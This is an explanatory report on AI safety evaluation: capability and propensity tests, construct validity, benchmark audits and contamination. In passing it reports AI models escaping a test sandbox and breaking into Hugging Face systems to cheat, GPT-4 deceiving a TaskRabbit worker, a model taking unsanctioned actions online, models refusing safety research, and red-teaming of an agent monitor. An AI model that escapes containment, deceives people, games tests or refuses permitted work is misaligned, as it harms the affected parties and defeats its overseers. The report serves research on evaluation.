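# AI evaluation as a research discipline: the work, skills and roles of quantitative evaluators at safety organisations

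## What AI evaluators measure, and for whom

AI evaluators test AI systems to find out what they can do and how they behave. Most of this work serves ordinary product development, such as checking whether a company's new model writes better code than the old one. Safety evaluation is a smaller branch. Safety evaluators test for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks. They also test for tendencies that would make a capable system hard to control, and for weaknesses in a model's safeguards. They work at the companies that train the models, at government institutes and at nonprofit organisations.

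An evaluation is a planned test of an AI system, run to support a stated claim about it. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the mechanics in two steps, giving the system an input and then applying grading logic to its output. Newcomers tend to overlook the claim the test is meant to support. If a model solves 60 of 100 hacking puzzles, that supports the claim that it can solve many puzzles of that sort. Claiming that the model could shut down a power station would need a separate argument about how the puzzles relate to power stations.

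### Capabilities, propensities and safeguards

A capability evaluation tests what a system can do when evaluators help it do its best. At UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, evaluators put a model in a simulated computer environment and have it look for a "flag", a string of letters and numbers that it is meant to find by exploiting security holes or taking programs apart. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the AI developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes a strict version called the "maximal capability evaluation". Testers run it before the model has safety guardrails, and they may use every aid they have, including extra training.

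*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition of capability: a system has the capability to do something just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". By this definition, a model that succeeds honestly and repeatedly has the capability, but one that fails doesn't necessarily lack it, because the evaluators may have supplied a poor prompt or the wrong tools, or the model may have declined. *Thinking about propensity evaluations* gives the familiar example of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model. It usually refused to write harmful content, but wrote it once users "jailbroke" the model, meaning that they tricked it past its training.

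Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, informally define a propensity as what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. The habit of refusing is one example. Capability scores alone predict behaviour poorly. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found that systems with similar capabilities performed differently, in predictable ways, when their propensities differed. It gives the example of a system with excellent communication skills but little inclination to manipulate, which is less likely to succeed at persuasion.

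The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) includes a propensity evaluation of a coding model from Meta. Separately from the model's abilities, it assessed honesty by looking for outputs that contradicted knowledge the model had retained from training. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models sabotage safety research. It found no confirmed cases, though models frequently refused to do the research.

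Romero and colleagues released test questions for 28 behavioural tendencies, or propensities, from risk aversion to ultracrepidarianism (answering as an expert when one is not). Each question has one option that serves the stated objective, one that expresses the tendency, and one that is wrong for an unrelated reason. A language model wrote the questions and labelled each with the range of levels of the tendency, on a scale from −3 to +3, at which the option serving the objective is correct. Another model rated the questions without seeing the labels. It gave exactly the same range for 30.5% of 8,374 questions and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. This is decent agreement on the approximate range but poor agreement on the exact one. The comparison concerns only the questions and does not measure the tendencies of any AI system.

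A safeguard test examines the training that makes a model refuse requests, the filters on its inputs and outputs, and the monitoring around it. The Frontier Model Forum's example from biology is a test of how well these protections stop a model from giving out information that would help someone create new pathogens. Evaluators also attack safeguards by hand. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents (models that act in steps and use tools), reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

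A high score on a dangerous capability does not imply a bad propensity, or the reverse. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a model can be dangerous because it obediently helps a malicious user. A model can also break rules without being able to do much damage. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a case that involved both problems. Models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The evaluation was designed to measure a capability, but the break-in also gave OpenAI strong evidence about the models' propensity to break rules.

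### One task from instruction to score

UK AISI's *Tutorial* for Inspect, the institute's open-source evaluation software, includes a short flag-hunting task that illustrates most of the vocabulary. An item is one question or task in a benchmark. (Inspect's word is "sample" and Anthropic's is "task".) Here, the item consists of a puzzle, its files and the correct flag. Inspect copies the files into a sandbox, an isolated environment where the model can't harm the tester's machine, and tells the model to explore the system with the available tools, find a flag in a certain format and submit it.

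A language model by itself only produces text. The scaffold is the software that lets it act. In this task, the model reasons about what to do and calls a tool, either a command line or a Python interpreter. The scaffold runs the command inside the sandbox and returns the result, and the loop repeats. For example, the model might list the files, notice one full of scrambled text, write a few lines of Python to decode it and submit what it finds. It has three attempts at an answer, and the run stops at 30 messages. The same model might score higher with 300 messages or better tools, so the result depends on both the model and the scaffold.

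The transcript is the full record of the run, including every command, every result and the final answer. A grader then turns this record into a score. Here the grader is a line of code that checks whether the submitted answer contains the correct flag. When many wordings could be right, a language model can grade the answer, and some tasks need a human expert. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment after the run. An agent may write that it has booked a flight when it hasn't, so the grader should check the airline's database for the reservation.

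Models behave differently from one run to the next, so evaluators repeat each item, which quickly produces a large number of transcripts. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* draws on 6,390 of them, from nine models that each attempted 71 flag-hunting tasks ten times. Many of these transcripts are over 10,000 words long.

### The chain of work

Running the model is one step in an evaluation, which starts with a question and moves to a construct, tasks, runs, scoring, analysis and a report. An error in an early step carries through to the later ones, and good work there rarely corrects it.

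CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, starts with the risk that a model could help a non-expert make a bioweapon. It narrows this to an outcome, such as a model supplying technically sound protocols, and then to something measurable, such as a score on a biology benchmark or the time a would-be attacker saves in planning. Evaluators who skip this step can end up measuring an impressive skill that has little to do with the risk. For example, CSIS notes that a model may explain uranium enrichment very well without supplying the centrifuges needed to do it.

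The construct is the ability or tendency that evaluators want to measure but cannot observe directly. Construct validity is the evidence that a score reflects the construct. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* reports that performance varies greatly between areas within cybersecurity. If a team tests only one area and calls the result "cyber capability", a low score will reassure people without good reason.

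Tasks can have mundane faults, such as incomplete instructions. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical computer work, showed that an agent could fail unfairly if an item asked for a script without saying where to save it and the grader then checked only one location. Anthropic advises that when a leading model scores 0% over many trials, the task is more likely to be at fault than the model. Incomplete instructions can also cause harm outside the test. In a UK AISI cyber evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, the agents had live internet access but no explicit rules for using it. According to OpenAI, the model took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way to the flag, and UK AISI thinks the missing rules may have contributed.

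A model's score depends heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and training used to bring out its full ability. Weak elicitation produces a low score that readers may mistake for safety. UK AISI acknowledges that it has a long way to go before it could claim to elicit as much ability as a determined user might. Conversely, the score comes out too high if evaluators tune their prompts on the same items they later use for the test, so the institute keeps separate sets of items for tuning and testing.

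A model's score can be too high or too low. UK AISI's staff read transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation the institute publishes, to make sure that cheating has not inflated the results. By contrast, a grader marked Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 as failing a task in which it found a loophole in an airline policy and used it to give the customer a better solution.

The same runs can yield very different numbers, depending on how success is defined. Suppose an agent succeeds in 75% of independent tries at a task. Its chance of at least one success in three tries, called pass@3, is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. Its chance of succeeding all three times, called pass^3, is 0.75³, or about 42%. Pass@3 is the relevant measure for someone worried about an attacker who can keep trying, while a company that sells a booking agent should care about pass^3. Analysts therefore need to specify which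 success rate they are reporting.

The last step is writing the report, where evaluators are tempted to claim too much. To guard against this, UK AISI approves its experiments and a draft of the report, including the kinds of headline statement it expects to make, before it starts work on the model. OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with its flagship model, to concede that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

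### Who uses the results

Developers use evaluations to decide what protections a model needs and whether to release it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that further tests led the company to rate Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It requires OpenAI to apply stronger safeguards during development and before release.

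Governments want to know what future AI models will be able to do, as well as what current ones can do. UK AISI describes its mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of the safety of advanced AI, and state evaluators can draw on national security information that companies lack. A developer close to a release date may need to know only whether a model has crossed a threshold, but a government also needs to know how close the next model will come. UK AISI therefore favours partial credit on hard tasks, which makes progress visible before any model completes them. It does not certify models as safe because it considers the science too young.

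METR publishes its measurements for the public as well as for governments and companies, and reviews developers' risk reports on their own models. Most outside researchers and ordinary readers, though, rely mainly on what developers choose to publish. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that the details of how developers reached their results can be scant. Even a full account would not settle how far the results apply. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results reveal much outside the specific settings of the test.

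### How the work became a field

Independent safety testing of the leading language models began in 2022 with ARC Evals (later METR), a small team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the team early access to GPT-4 and Claude, and it tested whether the models could acquire money and computing power and use them to copy themselves. Giving What We Can's *ARC Evals*, a profile for donors, reports that the team concluded the models were not capable of "fairly basic steps towards autonomous replication". But in an episode that became famous, GPT-4 pretended to be a person with impaired vision and persuaded a worker on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs.

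The British government founded its institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Within about a year of its founding, the institute had tested models before their release, made Inspect available for others to use, and built what it called one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world.

By January 2024, some evaluators had begun to worry about the quality of their own tests. That month, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research published *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024), which called for more rigour. It cited evidence that small changes in the format of a prompt had moved the accuracy of some open models by up to 76 percentage points. It also described how Google's Gemini Ultra had beaten GPT-4 on MMLU, a well-known benchmark of general knowledge, under one method of prompting and lost to it under another. Days later, Microsoft published a third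 method that put GPT-4 narrowly ahead again. Anyone trying to establish the upper limit of what a model could do therefore could not rule out that a new prompt would produce a higher score.

Apollo Research compared the field to aviation. Pioneers first worked on getting aeroplanes to fly. The industry then settled on informal norms from about 1920 to 1950, and after about 1960 it based its safety standards on statistical analysis and enforceable rules. By this account, practitioners in a mature science of evaluation could say precisely what a test measures, how much of the range of possible inputs it covers and whether the result holds in other conditions. They would get the same result when they repeated the test. They could also use today's systems to predict how future ones will behave, and offer statistical guarantees, for instance that a bad outcome happens less than once in 10,000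 normal uses.

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs, evaluators would need roughly 30,000 independent runs with no failures, and the runs would have to resemble normal use.

*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) focuses mainly on how closely evaluations resemble normal use. Its ten authors came from universities and from companies including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic. They argued that a science has theories that yield testable hypotheses, instruments that give consistent results, and findings that generalise beyond the experiment. It also refines its instruments and findings over time. They contrasted this with the habit of quickly building static benchmarks and expecting them to be obsolete within months.

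"Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems" draws three lessons from older industries. Measurements must track real-world performance, people must keep revising them, and somebody must pay for institutions to do the work. Its example of revision is car safety, where the industry at first concentrated on drivers' errors. As accidents kept rising, attention turned to seatbelts and the "crashworthiness" of the vehicle, and in Europe this later came to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. AI evaluation was still far from measuring real-world use. By December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with the system. Evaluation was also expensive. One run of HELM, a broad Stanford benchmark, on 30 models in 2022 took $38,000 in fees and 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, even though two companies let the researchers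 use their models for free.

The two texts agree on repeatability but differ in emphasis. Apollo Research wanted results reliable enough to hold up in a court case over a blocked release, while Weidinger and colleagues wanted results that hold for actual users in a hospital or a school. An evaluation could meet either standard and fail the other. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, judged capability evaluations "not on track for the role they are expected to play".

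NPR reported in September 2026 that no common standards govern how evaluators work with AI companies or what their reports must include. At the time, Anthropic was preparing to admit embedded evaluators with access much like an employee's. Several evaluation organisations have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for their work. Apollo Research's comparison with aviation would place AI evaluation somewhere in the decades of informal norms.

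## Turning a safety concern into a measurable quantity

Evaluators often start with a question that no test can answer directly, such as "can this model automate AI research?" Governments and developers care about the answer because a model with that ability could speed up the development of its own successors. Someone first has to decide what would count as automating research, find tasks that can stand in for it, and argue that success on those tasks shows that the model has the ability. Psychologists faced the same problem when they tried to measure traits such as anxiety and intelligence, and AI evaluators have borrowed much of their vocabulary.

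### Where construct validity comes from

In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what psychologists should investigate before they publish a test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), written by two of the committee's members, explained its main innovation, construct validation. Testers already knew how to compare a test with an outcome. For example, an employer might have applicants manipulate blocks because the scores may predict something the employer cares about. Testers could also define a body of material, such as the words a pupil should be able to spell, and sample from it. Construct validation is for qualities, such as the ability to automate AI research, for which nobody accepts any one outcome or body of material as an adequate definition.

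Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough if the tester only wants to predict sweating, but if the tester claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, someone can object that it might measure academic ambition instead. The tester then needs evidence that would differ between the two explanations. Ambition looks like a poor explanation if the scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims.

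On this view, a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", the set of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. People with different networks in mind can't rely on the same validation. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence may convince one that a test of aggressiveness works and the other that it doesn't.

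Validity is a matter of degree, and testers can sometimes put rough bounds on it. Squaring the correlation between two measures gives the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for. Suppose a test meant to measure creativity correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity by definition excludes knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the test's reliable variation has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, a tentative lower bound on the share that reflects creativity is 0.60², or 36%. That share therefore lies between 36% and 84%.

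Cronbach and Meehl also discuss coaching, which is relevant to AI models because developers can train them for particular benchmarks. A test is a valid measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their scores, but a poor one if coaching raises only the scores.

### From the worry to a number

In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapt a political science framework that separates four levels: the background concept, the systematised concept, the measurement instruments and the measurements. Their main example is text that demeans social groups, but the same steps work for AI research.

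The background concept is everything that people mean by a term. An engineer who talks about automating AI research may mean writing the code for experiments. A research director may mean deciding which experiments to run. An official who worries about the pace of progress may mean that a company could double its research output without hiring anyone. A model could meet the engineer's description but fall far short of the official's.

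The systematised concept is an explicit definition that ties the term to observable things. One possible definition is that a model automates AI research to the extent that it does the work of a leading developer's researchers without human help and to a standard they would accept. Evaluators then choose indicators, which are variables that capture the observable signs, and a rule for combining them. Suppose the indicators are success rates at four kinds of work, and a model scores 20% at choosing research questions, 80% at designing experiments, 90% at writing and running the code and 90% at interpreting the results. The average is 70%, and the lowest score is 20%. Someone estimating how much labour the model could save might use the average, but someone assessing whether research could continue with no people involved should look at the lowest score, because the work would stall at choosing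 research questions. The right rule depends on the original concern, so more data won't settle the choice.

Measurement instruments are the tasks, grading instructions and scoring code that produce the numbers. To test how well a model interprets results, a team might give it records from 50 finished experiments, some with a planted bug, and have experienced researchers grade its conclusions against written guidelines. Wallach and colleagues stress that choosing the graders is a substantive decision. Senior researchers might catch subtle mistakes that other graders would miss, but they cost more. The team can run a pilot study to find out where graders read the guidelines differently.

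Finally, the team applies the instruments to get measurements. It might find that the model reached an acceptable conclusion in 31 of the 50 experiments. How far that result generalises depends on where the experiments came from. If the team drew them from published papers, it probably left out most of the dead ends that researchers run into. Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues add in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems’ Capabilities* that evaluators should define the context and the metric as carefully as the concept. Here, that means specifying how long the model may work and how many attempts it gets.

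Wallach and colleagues want to separate disputes about the definition from disputes about the instruments. An economist or a policymaker can argue that the definition leaves out something important without reading any scoring code. In practice, evaluators go back and forth between the two. If grading whole projects costs too much, a team may narrow its definition to coding, and it should then narrow its claim too.

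### Six kinds of evidence

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) compares two conclusions that someone might draw when a model solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The conclusion that the model can also solve textbook linear algebra questions is fairly safe, because the two kinds of problem share many techniques. The conclusion that it reasons about mathematics at the level of a human expert needs far more support. Validity therefore depends on the claim as well as the test, and a bigger gap between the two calls for stronger evidence. The paper sorts that evidence into several kinds, six of which matter most for the AI research example.

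Content validity is the extent to which an evaluation covers all the relevant cases. To check it for a benchmark of AI research ability, evaluators could ask researchers at an AI developer to log their work for a few months, then compare the logs with the benchmark's items. If the researchers spend a third of their time deciding what to try next, and no item tests this, the benchmark's coverage is poor.

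An evaluation has structural validity if its scores reflect the structure of the construct. The definition above has four parts, so across models, scores on the coding items should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on the items on choosing questions. If all the items correlate about equally, the team has no grounds for reporting four separate skills.

Convergent validity means that the scores correlate with other measures of the same construct. The team could rank twenty models by benchmark score, then have researchers rate the models' work on real projects without knowing which model produced it. The two rankings should be similar. Discriminant validity means that the evaluation also distinguishes between constructs that ought to be separate. If the benchmark ranks the twenty models in almost the same order as a general knowledge quiz, it may be measuring something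 much broader than research ability.

External validity concerns whether the result holds in other settings. The team could repeat the evaluation at a second developer that uses different software, or with research ideas that nobody had thought of when the model was trained.

Unlike the other kinds of validity, consequential validity covers what happens when people interpret and use the scores. Suppose a developer tightens security only when a model scores above 60%. Evidence would include what the developer did with models that scored 55%, and whether any of them turned out to need the extra protection. It would also include signs that developers had begun training models on similar tasks while neglecting other parts of research.

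### How existing benchmarks fare

Few people who build benchmarks collect this much evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. The review began with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed those to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected the 445 that qualified and answered a standard set of questions about each.

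About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their items from datasets that were easy to get, and another 27% took some of them that way. Such items can have hidden quirks. For example, the AIME, a mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, and a model's success on them wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53% offered any evidence of construct validity.

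These figures describe only what the papers contain, and a benchmark could work well even if its paper never discusses validity. The reviewers' judgments were also somewhat subjective. When a second reviewer read 46 of the papers, agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out tests that companies release without peer review, so it is less informative about the in-house evaluations that safety teams run.

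Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked convergent and discriminant validity more directly by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks under four capability concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, and seven safety concepts, such as bias and refusal. They excluded four benchmarks on which the best models barely beat the typical one, and four on which answer format had distorted the rankings. For every pair of the remaining 48, they calculated how closely the two rankings of the models agreed. Benchmarks of the same concept should rank models similarly, and should agree with each other more than with benchmarks of other concepts.

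Safety benchmarks for the same concept often gave conflicting results. Many correlations within the sets of benchmarks for refusal, bias and detecting unsafe content were close to zero or negative, so a model could do well on one bias benchmark and badly on another. For capabilities, by contrast, rankings on reasoning benchmarks matched rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as well as they matched rankings on other reasoning benchmarks, which suggests that the two types may not measure separate abilities. An analysis of the models' answers to individual items gave broadly similar results.

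Desai and colleagues estimated the effects of shared format and shared concept together. They found that a shared format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by a language model, predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

They also examined BBQ, which is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to know. A model might pick John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by a margin of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). A rising BBQ score may therefore reflect better reasoning.

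Some benchmarks did work as intended. Researchers created over-refusal benchmarks to catch models that refuse harmless requests, and models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on these.

Safety benchmarks could be well made and still show low agreement. "Bias", for example, may be a loose name for several unrelated tendencies, so two good tests of it could rank models differently. High agreement among capability benchmarks may come from a general ability that helps with almost everything, which Desai and colleagues didn't adjust for. They also left out any task that takes more than one exchange with the model, so their results don't carry over directly to tests of agents.

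Correlations can't show how a model reached a particular answer. To study how people reach their answers, Cronbach and Meehl recommended watching them take the test, or changing the conditions and checking whether the scores respond as the theory predicts. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) uses the second method on AI agents that analyse biological data. Benchmarks for these agents supply a question and a dataset and mark the final answer. People take a correct answer as a sign that the agent analysed the data, but it may have remembered the answer or ruled out the other options.

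Zhang and Li took 18 questions about gene activity in single cells from a benchmark called BAISBench and made altered versions of the data for each. In some versions, they shuffled and renamed entries without affecting the answer. In others, they removed the evidence for the answer, or reversed it so that it pointed to a different option. They checked every edit with a statistic they had chosen in advance.

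Three Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and still answered 83% correctly with no data. The harmless edits changed their answers no more often than rerunning the models did. When Zhang and Li removed the evidence, the models still received 77% of the benchmark's credit. The agents reported that the data couldn't settle the question in only 35% of these runs, and they usually gave the original answer anyway. When Zhang and Li reversed the evidence, the agents followed it in 61% of runs.

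Zhang and Li then calculated what they call evidence-grounded accuracy. An agent gets credit for a correct answer only if it also changes its answer or gives a warning when the evidence disappears, and switches to the new answer when the evidence reverses. The Claude models fell from 95% on ordinary accuracy to 41% on this measure. Sonnet 5, which had answered every question correctly, scored 31%, below Haiku 4.5, which had been the least accurate at 87% but scored 56%. Part of Haiku's lead came from changing its answer without mentioning that evidence was missing.

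Prior knowledge seems to explain much of the gap. On ten of the questions, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance, while accuracy with data barely changed. Agents followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. They could analyse the data, but often relied on prior knowledge instead.

A human biologist might also distrust data that contradicted a well-known fact. The agents had to choose their answers from a list, and eighteen questions are too few for precise percentages. But the difference between analysis and memory matters for judging whether a model can automate research, because the answer to a new research question isn't in the training data.

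### Do benchmark results add up to claims about use?

Companies often argue from a benchmark to the real world in several steps, each supported by a different study. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that this reasoning can fail even when every study is sound. Companies have to show that the result at each step "projects" to new cases, in Reynolds's term, and that each step connects to the next.

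Sometimes separate studies leave an important failure unmeasured. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of legal questions about texts it is given, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a tool that searches for cases. These results don't establish that the reviewed memos will be reliable, because neither study checked whether the tool overlooks important cases. If it misses a decisive one in 20% of requests, and the lawyers don't search for themselves, a fifth of the final memos will be defective.

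An argument can also fail when the studies cover the same systems and the same tasks. Suppose two models each write code for 1,000 AI experiments, and a benchmark correctly predicts which will make fewer mistakes. The better model introduces 100 bugs and the weaker one 300, and human reviewers catch 90% of the 400. If they caught 90% of each model's bugs, 10 would remain from the better model and 30 from the weaker one. But the better model's bugs may be harder to spot. If reviewers catch 65 of its 100 bugs and 295 of the weaker model's 300, the overall catch rate is still 90%, but 35 bugs remain from the better model and 5 from the weaker one. The argument therefore requires an estimate of the chance that a bug survives review given the model's benchmark score, which can't be calculated from the average catch rate.

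Branford and Kraft (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that high scores bring AI companies prestige and public trust, which gives them a reason to present a limited technical result as evidence of "reasoning" or "safety". Journalists and regulators then repeat the claim. Companies can also tailor the models they submit to particular benchmarks. Branford and Kraft cite Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who said that the Llama 4 team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. Branford and Kraft conclude that the lack of construct validity, or of evidence for it, makes many benchmarks "largely useless". This conclusion is stronger than their main empirical source supports, because Bean and colleagues counted how many papers discussed validity and did not test whether the benchmarks worked.

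Defenders of benchmarks can reply that a test that doesn't support a broad claim may still support a narrower one. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, a generally valid measure of that skill, even though scores have probably risen partly because the problems leaked into training data. They have more doubts when people cite it as evidence of logical reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues add that changes in training methods that improve scores on several benchmarks tend to improve performance on new, real-world tasks too. That is a good reason to use benchmarks to compare methods, but it doesn't establish what any one model can do in a laboratory or a law firm.

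A crude measure can also become a good one. Cronbach and Meehl point out that people first judged temperature by touch, and valued the thermometer because it roughly agreed with what they felt. The thermometer then proved more consistent than touch. Samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and physicists eventually had a theory that explained why. Touch is no longer the standard for checking a thermometer. Benchmarks could improve in the same way, but they would first have to show similar regularities, and the bias and refusal benchmarks that Desai and colleagues examined don't yet agree with each other.

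Reynolds accepts that benchmarks may be useful for choosing which systems to test further, and suggests two ways to get closer to real use. Evaluators can run several systems through both the benchmark and the real task, and see whether the scores predict the results. One system isn't enough, because its benchmark score never varies. Or they can study the real task directly. To study automated AI research, a developer could give a model real projects, have its usual reviewers judge the work, and count how much they accept. Nobody can run the equivalent test for an engineered pandemic or an attack on a power grid, so evaluators of those risks must rely on indirect evidence and defend each step of the argument.

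## Designing tasks and checking a benchmark

Once a team has defined what it wants to measure, someone has to write tasks that measure it. These tasks often have faults, even in benchmarks the whole industry relies on. Audits in 2026 found that about 30% of the tasks in one leading coding benchmark were broken and 42% of the problems in a leading mathematics benchmark had errors.

### Making a task, step by step

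The work starts with a threat model, an account of how an AI system could cause serious harm. One long-standing worry is that a model could copy itself onto servers its developer doesn't control. In an undated advert for someone to lead the production of its evaluations, METR lists expertise that would help assess such threats, including running large models on unusual hardware, coordinating many agents over secure channels, and cybercrime. The team turns the threat model into a specification, which sets out the ability to test, the tools and time allowed, and what counts as success. For example, the model under test might have eight hours to get a second language model running on a server with too little memory for it.

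Next, someone who knows the field writes the task. An engineer who has fitted large models onto small servers, for example, knows which problems come up and what a competent colleague would need to be told. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, expert mathematicians write and vet the problems in FrontierMath, the research organisation's mathematics benchmark, and a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours. Adapting existing work takes less effort. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the programming benchmark SWE-bench takes problem reports from 12 open-source software projects and requires the model to fix the code.

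The author also supplies a reference solution, which shows that the task can be done and gives the team something to test the grader with. SWE-bench uses the change that the project's own programmers made.

Its scoring rule uses two sets of tests. One set fails on the original code and passes on correctly repaired code. The other passes on both, and checks that the repair hasn't broken anything else. The model sees neither set, and its repair has to pass every test. In FrontierMath, the model submits a short program that returns its answer, and it gets one point or none. For the server task, a grader could send the server 20 prompts and compare its replies with those of a correctly installed copy.

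Trial runs show whether the testing setup works. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a July 2025 test of xAI's Grok 4 on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. Grok 4 scored 2%, but connection errors affected 8 of the 48 problems, and Epoch generally marked these wrong under its rules. In November 2025, Epoch raised the limit on how much text a model could process per problem tenfold, because models were increasingly hitting it. The old limit may have lowered some earlier scores.

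Someone who hasn't seen the solution should also attempt the task. One duty in METR's advert for research engineers is to validate evaluations by analysing how people perform on them. The team also needs to look for ways to pass the task without the ability it is meant to test. On the server task, an agent could forward the 20 prompts to a commercial chatbot and return its replies, so the team might cut off internet access.

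Some shortcuts are harder to foresee. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes one in a deduction test from an older benchmark, bAbI. A typical item says that wolves are afraid of mice and Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. When the researchers grouped the items by how different models performed on them, items with the same correct answer mostly ended up together. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and nearly all those with the answer "wolf" into another. A model's score therefore depended partly on which animals it tended to name.

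Finally, the team keeps some tasks private, as a hold-out set. Epoch has published only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems.

### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated if a model's training data included its items or their solutions. OpenAI compares this to giving students the questions and answers before an exam. The students may not memorise the answers, but they will do better than students who never saw them. Benchmarks built from public material, such as SWE-bench, are especially prone to contamination.

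Evaluators can test for contamination by asking a model to recite benchmark items. In early 2026, OpenAI did this for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that engineers had checked. For each problem, GPT-5 had the description, reference solution and tests, and spent 15 turns trying to elicit these details from another model. A judge model rated how much new information the target model revealed, and another judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer itself. The three target models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all reproduced exact details of some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's ID, produced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers.

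This shows exposure but not how much it raised the scores. Stronger evidence of an effect is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description didn't ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from a later version of the software.

Evaluators can also check for contamination by comparing scores on exposed and private items. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in the original Tier 4, while Epoch withholds the other 20. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a similar gap for GPT-5.2 Pro, 18% against 50%. Contamination would instead raise scores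 on the problems OpenAI could see, but the withheld problems may be easier, which could hide some contamination. On the easier Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems OpenAI could see, 52% against 42%. Epoch considered neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps statistically significant.

Contaminated questions aren't always easier for models. *BenchMarker* (2026) presents a toolkit for finding faults in multiple-choice benchmarks. The toolkit flagged 45% of the questions it examined from the general knowledge benchmark MMLU as contaminated, and these were easier for models than the rest. On another benchmark, CQA, it flagged 6%, and these were slightly harder than the rest.

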